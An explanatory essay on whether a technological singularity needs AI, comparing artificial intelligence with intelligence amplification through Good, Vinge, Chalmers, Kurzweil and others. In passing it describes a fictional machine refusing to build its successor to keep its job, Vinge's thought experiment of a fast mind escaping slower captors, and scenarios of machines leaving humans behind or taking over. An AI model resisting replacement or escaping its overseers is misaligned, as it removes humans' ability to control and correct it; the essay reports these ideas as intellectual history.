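# Does the technological singularity depend on AI? Artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification as two routes to an intelligence explosion

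## What are the singularity, the intelligence explosion and intelligence amplification?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which minds smarter than any human begin to drive technological progress. Most people who expect it think it will come from artificial intelligence (AI). In their scenario, engineers build a machine that can improve its own design, the improved machine does the same, and humans fall permanently behind. This feedback process, in which smarter minds create still smarter ones, is the intelligence explosion. In principle it could also happen without AI, if people found ways to raise human intelligence and used the gains to raise it further. Raising human intelligence, rather than building a separate artificial mind, is usually called intelligence amplification (IA).

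The word "singularity" entered the subject through a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the way it was changing human life. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in any familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. His sentence does not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann had spent much of his last years on computing and a theory of automata.

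In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero from above and has no value at zero. Steady growth never produces such a point, because a quantity that doubles every ten years still has a finite value at every date. But if the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. A real technology would reach physical limits long before that, so the word is a metaphor for a time after which past trends no longer help predict the future.

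The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave "singularity" its present meaning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intellect, without which the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Some writers still use the word more loosely, for any great upheaval caused by new technology. On that reading, very cheap manufacturing could bring about the singularity, whereas on Vinge's we have to ask whose minds would be behind it.

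### Good's intelligence explosion

The feedback process got its name from the British statistician I. J. Good, who worked up some talks he had given in 1962 and 1963 into a long paper, most of it about memory, meaning and the brain. In it Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument from there takes only a few lines:

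1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than any human.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so on. This is the "intelligence explosion", and it leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

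Good does not explain why step 3 holds, but the reasoning is simple. The first such machine is presumably about the best that humans can design. Since it designs better than they do, it can produce something better than itself, unless it is already as good as a machine can be.

Step 4 is harder. Good's definition compares the machine with humans, so it doesn't establish how good the second machine is at design compared with the first. For the process to continue, each machine has to be a better designer than the one before, by enough to make up for the easy improvements having already been made. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't estimate the size of the steps or the time between them. If the steps shrank, the process could just as well peter out. Much of the later dispute about the intelligence explosion is about this gap in the argument.

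Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person was not worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the ordinary way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. The doubling is a guess, and the reply depends on it. If going from ordinary to superhuman ability were very expensive, Bowden would have had a point. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

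Good was also unsure that the outcome would be a happy one. He suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value one estimate had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. But he noted that the machine's value might instead be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

Good's definition specifies a machine, but his argument depends only on a mind that surpasses humans at making minds. A person whose intelligence had been raised far enough by biology or surgery would satisfy steps 2 to 4 as well as a computer would, so long as the gain extended to the work of raising intelligence further. The broader word "superintelligence" is therefore more useful here than Good's own term. It means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain, whether it runs on chips, neurons or some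 mixture of the two.

### Faster minds and better minds

A mind could exceed a human one by thinking the same sort of thoughts faster, or by thinking thoughts that no human could have at any speed. Vinge called the faster kind "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, one week for the captors is about 19,000 years for the prisoner.

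Strong superhumanity would involve more than faster thinking, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. He illustrated the point with a dog whose mind runs enormously fast, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no. At the same million-fold speed-up, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

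The dog example relies on intuition. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), an older paper by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, makes much the same point with numbers. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In the paper's example, a problem has a thousand components, each of which can take any of a hundred values. A solver that has to try every combination faces 100 to the power of 1,000 of them, and at one trial a second the search takes a number of years nearly two thousand digits long. Making the solver a trillion times faster removes only twelve of those digits. But if the solver can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at the original speed. The better method makes the problem solvable when the extra speed does not. It works only on problems that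 can be divided into parts and solved separately, as Ashby suspected many social and economic problems partly can.

Speed also matters. A dog cannot do research however fast it thinks, but a human scientist who did a thousand years of work in nine hours might well discover how to build a better kind of mind. So a mind that is only faster than a human's could be enough to start an intelligence explosion, even if the minds that result are also better in quality. In practice, a different kind of mind can also be faster at solving problems. Vinge observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster.

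### Intelligence amplification

The idea of an "intelligence-amplifier" also comes from Ashby's paper, though he meant something different from what people mean by the term now. He observed that society faces problems beyond anyone's understanding, and that the usual remedy, finding a Napoleon or an Archimedes, cannot do much because tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. The Romans, he said, had the same problem with muscle power. They may have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the real advance came when engineers such as James Watt harnessed natural sources of power. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower, though his muscles supply only about a tenth of one. Ashby calculated, half-jokingly, that amplifying an IQ of 100 by the same ratio would give an IQ of a million.

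To build an intelligence amplifier, Ashby proposed treating intelligence as selection. Any random source can produce possible answers, so the skill lies in picking the right one. A small selection can also lead to a much larger one. If a man chooses between two plumbers, he makes a selection of one bit. His secretary then makes a selection of 15.6 bits by finding that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory. In the same way, a designer could set a target for a whole economy, such as unemployment below 100,000 and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and build a machine that rejects arrangements until it reaches one that meets the target.

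Ashby demonstrated this with a small working device, the Homeostat, which had four interconnected boxes, each with a needle, and about 300,000 randomly chosen settings. Whenever the needles would not stay at the centre, the device tried other settings until they did. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would succeed. So the machine solves the problem, and its user is no cleverer afterwards. Most people today would call that AI. Ashby compared improving people to breeding slaves, and thought it the wrong approach.

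The modern sense of IA owes more to work from the next few years. The American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers to help people work out what a problem was, whereas existing machines only solved problems that somebody had already formulated. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that humans would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work. In biology, "symbiosis" means two unlike organisms living in close association. No such partnership between people and computers existed yet, he wrote, but he hoped that within not too many years brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" and that the pair would think as no human brain had ever thought. By coupling he meant close cooperation between a person and a machine, which does not require an implant.

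Two years later the American engineer Douglas Engelbart published a report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, that focused on the person. He wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including problems that had previously seemed insoluble. This meant improving their whole way of working, including methods and notation as well as electronic equipment. He also saw that people's current tools limit how well they can handle information, which in turn limits how well they can invent better tools. This is a feedback process with humans inside it, but unlike Good, Engelbart did not claim that it must run away.

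Good saw such partnerships as a stage on the way to an ultraintelligent machine. Until one was built, he thought, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had remarked to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", and Good thought a chess player could already use one quite effectively in that way. He expected the successes of these teams to attract the money to build an ultraintelligent machine.

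Vinge presented intelligence amplification (IA) as an alternative to AI for reaching superhuman intelligence. He defined it broadly, counting every improvement in people's ability to access and communicate information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence, which would include public libraries. The term now covers ordinary tools, brain–computer interfaces (devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a computer) and biological changes to the brain. These differ enormously in how far they could raise a person's intelligence beyond the normal human range.

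A tax return can illustrate the difference between IA and AI. A woman who does her accounts in a spreadsheet decides what to enter, notices when a total looks wrong and understands the result better than she would have with pencil and paper. The spreadsheet modestly amplifies her intelligence. A program that reads her bank statements and files the return without her involvement is AI. Plenty of software can work in either way, depending on how much of the thinking its user hands over.

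There are therefore two possible routes to an intelligence explosion, an AI route through artificial minds and an amplification route through smarter humans. Whether a singularity needs the AI route is open to dispute, since Vinge also listed networks, interfaces and biology as ways to superhuman minds. People also disagree about whether the singularity is an event or a merger, because the American inventor Ray Kurzweil includes the joining of human minds with machine intelligence in the singularity. It is also unclear when either route could lead to an intelligence explosion. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

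## Does the singularity have to come from AI?

Someone who believes that the singularity depends on AI could mean any of three things:

- AI is part of the definition. A world transformed by genetically enhanced geniuses would then not count as a singularity, however strange it became.
- AI is the only possible cause. Such a world might deserve the name, but work on human brains could never take anyone that far.
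- AI is a necessary tool. The superhuman minds might turn out to be human, but nobody would get to them without AI's help on the way.

Whether the claim about the definition is right depends mostly on which author you read, but the claim about tools is harder to dismiss.

### AI in the definition

Some definitions do include AI. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, and more than forty years later Chalmers (2010) began *The Singularity* by asking what happens when machines become more intelligent than humans, though he also discussed enhanced brains. For Muehlhauser (2012), an intelligence explosion requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". Definitions like this rule out a singularity without AI.

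Vinge wrote of technology creating "entities" with greater-than-human intelligence, and a person could be such an entity. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he made this clearer by writing that we may "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated the subject for years, mostly prefer Good's picture of a feedback loop, but they accept that the loop could include people with altered genes or computer-augmented brains as well as computers. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Steinhart and colleagues described a still looser usage, in which genetic engineering or nanotechnology could bring on the singularity, as could AI and robotics.

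Vinge's definition is narrower than that, and he used a book by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent to show what it leaves out. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Stent predicted that progress would soon end because it had succeeded. Dickerson and Delbruck, two Caltech professors, each explained his reasoning in a review of the book. Stent argued that progress comes from people with a strong urge to control the world around them, and that insecurity breeds this urge. Once a society has overcome hunger, cold and disease, parents raise children who feel less of it. He also thought that chemistry and biology had few deep questions left and that physics would become too expensive. If people avoided war, they would settle into a comfortable, idle culture, which he compared to Polynesia.

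Vinge thought that a world of powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up" would seem like a golden age, but progress would stop. It would not be a singularity, because the minds in charge would be the same as ours, so we could understand such a world.

One of Stent's reasons for his forecast shows why superhuman minds would overturn it. He granted that mathematics could go on forever, since Gödel had proved that no fixed set of axioms settles every mathematical question, but he doubted that evolution had equipped the human brain for the mathematics of the future. If the brain is the limit, a better brain would remove it. Vinge (1993) reports in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the paper behind his essay, that Stent himself said transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast. That intelligence could belong to an improved human or to a machine.

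Stent may have been wrong about human nature. Dickerson objected that the invention of farming, the last comparable jump in wealth, did not make people idle. The surplus freed some of them to become artisans, and cities and writing followed. But even if abundance led to another ten thousand years of inventions by people of ordinary intelligence, that would not be a singularity by Vinge's definition.

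### Vinge's four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce superhuman intelligence, which he expected within about thirty years:

1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
3. Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that we could reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
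4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the computer route is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge classed networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, and Vinge (2005) wrote that amplification could come from either interface research or bioscience. He took these routes seriously. In the 1993 paper, he remarked that the internet was advancing faster than the other amplification projects he had in mind and might bring on the singularity before anything else. He already credited the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, with keeping the world's computers from breaking down under their own complexity.

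Vinge also thought amplification was very likely a much easier way to superhuman minds than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Building an AI requires finding out what a human mind is and then constructing a machine that is all of that, while amplification starts with a mind that already works. He offered two precedents from biology, which he admitted were conjectural, for something new starting out attached to something that already functions. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution.

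The argument assumes that people must understand the mind before they can build one, which now looks less plausible. Good agreed that designers would need to know more about the brain or about thought, but he expected an artificial neural network to work out much of the detail. Given suitable settings, it would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does, and its makers might not need a detailed theory of meaning. AI developers have since made a lot of progress by training networks on huge amounts of data, without any agreed theory of how people think.

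The rest of Vinge's case still stands, since a human brain already has language, common sense and curiosity. But that doesn't guarantee that further improvement is easy. Chalmers raised the objection to AI that human intelligence may be a local maximum, meaning that no easy path leads from systems like us to more intelligent ones. He thought this not very plausible. If he was wrong, it would be a worse problem for amplification, which has to start from systems like us, than for AI, whose developers can start somewhere else. Vinge also warned that sticking a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

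### Good's argument without the machine

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seems to apply to an enhanced person as well as to a machine, but it works only if making minds is an intellectual activity. Designing a machine clearly is, but parents don't design their child's brain, and making them cleverer would not make them any better at producing clever children. So the argument applies to people only if the smarter mind improves other minds through research, for instance by finding a drug, a genetic change or an implant that no ordinary scientist would have found. Good did not reserve ultraintelligence for machines. He noted that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human and added, presumably as a joke, that some whales might be ultraintelligent. Even if some are, this has not led to an explosion, because whales do no research on brains.

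Intelligence amplification could also lead to an intelligence explosion exactly as Good described it. A person with superhuman intelligence would be better than everyone else at designing machines, so instead of working on brains, she could design the ultraintelligent machine that ordinary engineers had failed to build. AI would then not be the only possible cause of an intelligence explosion, because a human being would have started this one, but it would still account for most of the explosion.

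### Chalmers and the extendible method

Chalmers put the argument into a form that makes it easier to see where AI comes in. He used "AI" for an artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argued from three premises:

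1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

These premises imply that there will be AI++. Chalmers defined the timescales generously, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a disaster, a deliberate ban or a lack of interest, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

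The argument for premise 2 relies on the idea of an extendible method, a way of making minds that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. If programmers write a human-level AI, they can probably write a better version. If they train one, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer. Ordinary reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible because, as Chalmers observed, having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. He allowed that genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible, and the biological version of the amplification route is in effect an attempt to do this.

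The computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a much stricter test for an extendible method. Each program in the series would have to quickly solve every problem up to a certain size, with that size increasing at each step, in a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Muehlhauser replied that an intelligence explosion does not require this. He seems right, since humans can't solve such problems quickly either, and a mind could be far better than ours at research without that ability.

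Premise 3 is Good's feedback process, and it relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the forty-ninth generation. But Chalmers also considered a case in which a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%.

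The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine. Chalmers showed that it requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, which need not be a single thing called intelligence. We must be able to create systems with more of this capacity than we have, and having more of it must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to create such systems. His example was programming ability. For enhanced humans, the capacity would be skill in whichever science raises intelligence. A drug that improved people's memory and arithmetic but didn't make them better at pharmacology would make them cleverer without starting an intelligence explosion.

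Chalmers accepted that brain enhancement is a path to greater-than-human intelligence that does not require AI first. The enhancement could be genetic, pharmacological, surgical or even educational, and enhanced people might find further methods that we could not. But he suspected that enhancement which keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits. He thought people would eventually either replace the biological core or design wholly new systems.

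Hutter (2012), a computer scientist responding to Chalmers in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, was more pessimistic about biology. He thought physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering. However, he defined a singularity as infinite change in a finite time, and he believed the laws of physics probably prevent that for computers too. He still accepted computers as a close enough approximation because they are so far from their physical limits. Neither he nor Chalmers estimated how far a biological brain could go, so their views on its limits are informed guesses. If they are right, amplification would reach its limit before AI++, but it might still produce people smarter than anyone now alive, and on Vinge's definition a singularity could begin with those people.

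### AI as a tool

Vinge's claim that every route depends on better hardware doesn't show that every route needs AI. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that computers, networks and interfaces all depend on improvements in hardware, and in a 2003 annotation he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. He didn't explain how, but geneticists need computers to read and compare genomes. They can still do a great deal of genetics with ordinary statistical software, without AI.

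In parts of Vinge's argument, hardware progress depends on AI. He considered the possibility that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Automated design on that scale is itself a kind of AI. Vinge's later talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* describes such a future, the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which human-level AI never arrives, and neither do other technologies that needed something like AI for their greatest success, such as general-purpose nanotechnology.

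In 2010, Vinge called the range of projects that might lead to a singularity one of the strongest arguments for expecting it. The four routes all depend on hardware, so their chances of success are not independent, which weakens his argument.

These routes would not necessarily all fail together. By 2003 Vinge thought the strongest objection to the singularity was software. People might build powerful enough computers and still be unable to organize the parts into anything superhuman. He summed this up in a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If a computer ten times as powerful gives one step of improvement, a computer a million times as powerful gives only six. That would rule out artificial minds and probably the more ambitious interfaces. It would matter much less to geneticists, because their software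 does not have to think.

The claim that AI is a necessary tool for intelligence amplification therefore goes too far if it means that amplification can't begin without AI, but researchers would quite plausibly find AI very useful. The more useful it is, the less it resembles a tool. A program that sorts genetic data for a biologist is a tool. But if an AI chooses the genetic changes, plans the trials and interprets the results better than any biologist could, a superhuman mind is already driving progress before anyone has become smarter.

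### Emulated brains and borrowed thinking

All of these authors would count a person whose intelligence has risen through genes or drugs alone as a case of amplification. Whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain did, is harder to classify. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain. Chalmers counted it as AI because the mind would run on a computer. He argued that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it, and that there will therefore be AI. But Vinge grouped "mind uploads" with intelligence amplification, among the human-centred possibilities, because the mind would have come from a person.

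Brain emulation belongs on the AI route because, once the first emulation worked, its operators could copy it thousands of times, run it on faster hardware and edit it, which nobody can do to a living brain. Chalmers thought that emulated brains on fast hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ much sooner than we could. Emulation is not an extendible method by itself, since a more accurate emulation of an average accountant would still have an average accountant's abilities. Going further would take another technique, such as modifying the emulation. The line between AI and intelligence amplification blurs here because the emulation's memories, character and aims would all come from a human being. If the accountant regarded the emulation as a continuation of her own life, she would see improvements to it as amplification of her own intelligence.

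The other awkward case is a person who relies on an AI for most of the thinking. A chemist might take her hypotheses from an AI, let it plan the experiments and approve its reports. Chalmers stipulated that any thinking system with non-biological components counts as artificial. He included people with brain implants and "extended minds", his and Andy Clark's term for minds that include tools outside the head. The chemist and her AI would then be an AI+ if they were intelligent enough together. But the rule also seems to cover somebody with a PhD and a good workstation, who Vinge thought in 1993 could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. Vinge called that amplification. Chalmers's rule counts the whole interface route as AI, and probably networks too, which leaves only biological methods as amplification. He adopted it to set a baseline for his own argument, so it cannot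 settle whether the singularity needs AI.

It is more informative to ask whether the human or the AI makes the difference. If another competent chemist took over and the discoveries were just as good, while a newer AI made them much better, the intelligence is coming from the AI and the pair belongs on the AI route. A mathematician who uses a program to check her algebra belongs on the amplification route, because replacing her would affect the results more than upgrading the program. The boundary is not sharp, and each improvement in the AI moves the pair a little closer to the AI route without anybody deciding to change routes. Hutter expected such a shift in any technologically augmented brain, with the artificial part undergoing the explosion and becoming so dominant that the biological part was eventually superfluous.

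The organic brain might become superfluous for solving problems but still supply desires and goals. Vinge borrowed this picture from the science-fiction writer David Brin. In it, the computer acts as an extra layer of cortex that supplies processing power. A chemist might then still decide which diseases to work on long after she had stopped contributing to the chemistry.

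## Is the singularity a moment or a merger with machines?

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the merging of human minds with artificial intelligence. Writers who follow Vinge use it for the time when a smarter-than-human mind first drives progress, whether or not anyone has merged with a machine. Most writers would struggle to classify a woman who supplies the goals while a computer does most of her thinking, but for Kurzweil she would be an early sign of the singularity.

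### Kurzweil's merger

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divided all of history, starting with physics and chemistry, into six epochs and placed the singularity in the fifth, when human technology merges with human intelligence. He expected the merger to happen gradually, as people added implants to their brains and the non-biological share of their thinking grew.

Kurzweil's definition has not changed since. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects nanotechnology to let people extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving them millions of times the computing power they were born with. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes. He has also spoken of a billionfold gain in effective intelligence, in a remark that appears in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). But someone with a million times the computing power would not necessarily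 be a million times more intelligent, and Ashby's arithmetic showed how little raw speed helps with some problems.

Kurzweil expects the merger because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design. The mathematics appears in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange with the philosopher Max More, an early advocate of using technology to go beyond human limits. In it, V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

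1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = C₁W.
2. Computers help people to learn, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = C₂V.
3. Putting these together gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, and so does computing power.

Kurzweil added that the growth rate had also been rising. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. Even this faster growth never reaches infinity, which would take stronger feedback. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to W², for example, W would equal 1/(a − kt) for some constants a and k, which goes to infinity when t reaches a/k. Kurzweil chose the word "singularity" because the change would be too radical for us to comprehend with our present intelligence, and he doesn't claim that growth becomes infinite.

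His later figures fit steady exponential growth better than a rising growth rate. In 2024 he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which means it doubled every sixteen or seventeen months. The New Republic's *The Prophet* puts the gain over eighty years at 20 quadrillion times, or a doubling about every eighteen months. So recent growth has been slightly faster than the long-run average, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2002.

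Kurzweil accepts that any one technology levels off, as vacuum tubes did, but he expects a new one to take over each time. The neuroscientist David Linden raised a more difficult objection to the merger, that Kurzweil was confusing the collection of biological data with insight into biology. By Kurzweil's count, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell by about 99.997% between his two books, but our understanding of genes did not improve nearly as much. Cheap computing may well be enough for AI, but joining a computer to a brain also requires understanding the brain.

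### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI, complained that people kept mashing separate ideas together into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than our own past leads us to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. |
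| Event horizon | Vinge | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on them, the future will be different in kind. | Nobody can know what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future after it is completely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make still smarter ones, which creates a feedback loop. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence quickly surges to superintelligence. |

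The core claims support one another. Accelerating technology could lead to smarter-than-human minds, which would make the world very strange and might improve themselves.

The strong claims of the three schools conflict. Suppose someone forecasts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors that makes computers more powerful, past the arrival of superhuman AI. She is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which should be impossible according to the strong event-horizon claim. She is also assuming that progress keeps to its old curve after minds as fast as transistors take over the research, when an intelligence explosion would make it much faster. The other two schools also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out, because predicting that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits means predicting what happens after the event horizon.

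None of the schools' core claims includes a merger with machines. Brain–computer interfaces come up in two of the schools, but only as a way of making smarter minds. Yudkowsky counted Kurzweil among the believers in accelerating change because of Kurzweil's curves, but left out the merger, which is what Kurzweil says the singularity is. This may mean that merger isn't essential to the idea, but Yudkowsky advocated one of the schools himself, so he was hardly a neutral judge.

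### Does a singularity need a merger?

Two invented histories can test this. In one, an AI system becomes a better researcher than any human. Within five years, the system and its successors are designing most new drugs, materials and computers, and human scientists can no longer follow their reasoning. Only a few patients have brain implants. Twenty years later, the machines work out how to connect a healthy brain to a computer safely, and a third of all adults sign up. If the singularity starts when smarter minds begin to drive progress, it started with the first system. If it is the merger of humans with machines, it came about twenty-five years later, when the world was already unrecognizable, and it would never have come if everyone had refused the connection.

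In the other history, AI never becomes more than a competent assistant, but a dozen neuroscientists fit themselves with an interface that lets them keep far larger problems in mind. They soon outdo everybody else in their field and use their new abilities to design a better interface. Here the merger causes the singularity, which has roughly the same date under both definitions.

A merger might also happen without a singularity. Suppose a billion people use interfaces to look up facts and send messages by thought. They have merged with machines, but if none of them can outthink the best scientists who have no interface, research will go on much as before. Kurzweil could fairly reply that he means a merger that multiplies intelligence millions of times. But an equally large gain in a separate machine would also transform the world, so the gain matters rather than the merger. A merger is therefore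 neither necessary nor sufficient for minds smarter than any human to drive progress.

Kurzweil's forecast resembles the first history. According to the jacket of his 2024 book, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and the singularity will follow by 2045. By the other definition, the singularity in this forecast would come years before 2045.

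There is still a case for his usage. If people take in each new AI ability as it appears, there may never be a day when another mind overtakes ours, because the smartest minds will always be partly human. It also matters a great deal to us whether we take part in what follows or only watch it. In a version of the singularity that More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, superintelligent AI leaves people behind in a runaway acceleration and "humans have no guaranteed place". Anyone who cares about the future of humanity has good reason to want a different word for that.

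The case for merger depends on people keeping up with AI, and nobody knows whether they will. If the definition of the singularity included merger, a complete takeover by machines that had not merged with people wouldn't count as one. It makes more sense to treat merger as a forecast about the singularity, and that forecast may be wrong.

### In what sense is it a moment?

The rival view, that the singularity is a moment, is not entirely clear either. Put simply, the singularity is then the time when humans stop being the smartest minds. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, deny that such a time could exist, because "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing." A human learns by living in a body with needs, whereas a language model has neither and has read more than anyone could in a thousand lifetimes. It already drafts contracts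 better than nearly all of us but fails at some things any child can do.

This is a good objection to looking for the day when AI becomes smarter than humans in general. It is weaker against a definition based on who drives progress, which only requires us to ask whose work is producing the discoveries. AI could lead in mathematics, say, years before it leads in biology, so the answer might be a period of several years. Historians agree that the Industrial Revolution happened, even though they have the same trouble dating its start.

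People also use "moment" to mean that the change will be very fast. Vinge wrote that it might throw out the old rules "in the blink of an eye", which More disliked because it came close to encouraging belief in a religious rapture. He expected a surge that might take decades and reach some people before others, perhaps with very long lives arriving before superintelligence. Kurzweil agreed that the laws of technological evolution implied at least a surge. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, separates the singularity from the "takeoff", meaning the transition to superintelligence, which could be sudden or gradual. Its example is the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts a slow takeoff but thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. Growth can be continuous and still become extremely fast. How fast the change happens is therefore a separate question from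 whether a smarter mind is in charge.

The third possible meaning is a limit to prediction. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it did, but you could still predict that it would beat you. We might likewise be able to foresee some of what superhuman minds will achieve without foreseeing how.

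The limit to prediction also moves. Suppose that somebody in 2000 could see twenty years ahead, and that by 2020 faster progress let her see only ten. Her horizon would have moved from 2020 to 2030. As More pointed out, the horizon moves later even as the distance to it shrinks, so it need not have a fixed date. Kurzweil added that someone will understand whatever happens, if only a superintelligence, and he expects people who enhance themselves to keep up. In that case, people who accepted the interface would find the change fast but comprehensible, and only those who refused it would be unable to follow it.

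In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam objects to the whole idea of a singularity. He argues that the term means dividing by zero, and that being twice as smart as a human does not let you make yourself infinitely smart. He also expects progress to get harder, because for a large class of computing problems exponentially more computing power brings only roughly linear progress, and pharmaceutical research has been slowing down exponentially. He adds that corporations, which he regards as superhuman intelligences of a kind, have not undergone an intelligence explosion. This example is weak, since corporations think with human brains. The futurist George Dvorsky replies that nobody claims the rise would be infinite, only that it would be very large and fairly quick. They agree that "singularity" has too many meanings and that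 people should use more specific terms.

Naam is right that the curve need not have a break in it, but a threshold doesn't require one. A girl who grows five centimetres a year will one day be taller than her mother, although her growth chart shows nothing unusual on that date. The smoother the curve, the more we need a threshold to identify a moment. Kurzweil writes of passing the "knee of the curve", but an exponential has no knee. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in any ten years, and the apparent bend depends on the scale of the graph. To pick a date, he had to compare the curve with something else, and in 2005 he compared it with the combined capacity of all human brains.

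### Claims that it has begun

Several technology executives have said that the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He said people were using AI to do faster AI research, which he called a "larval version" of self-improvement, and conceded that this was not the same as a system updating its own code without help. Fortune (2025) took his event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is more than he claimed. Altman used Vinge's vocabulary for something much closer to accelerating change. An event horizon should hide what lies beyond it, yet he forecast useful robots for 2027. He also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly".

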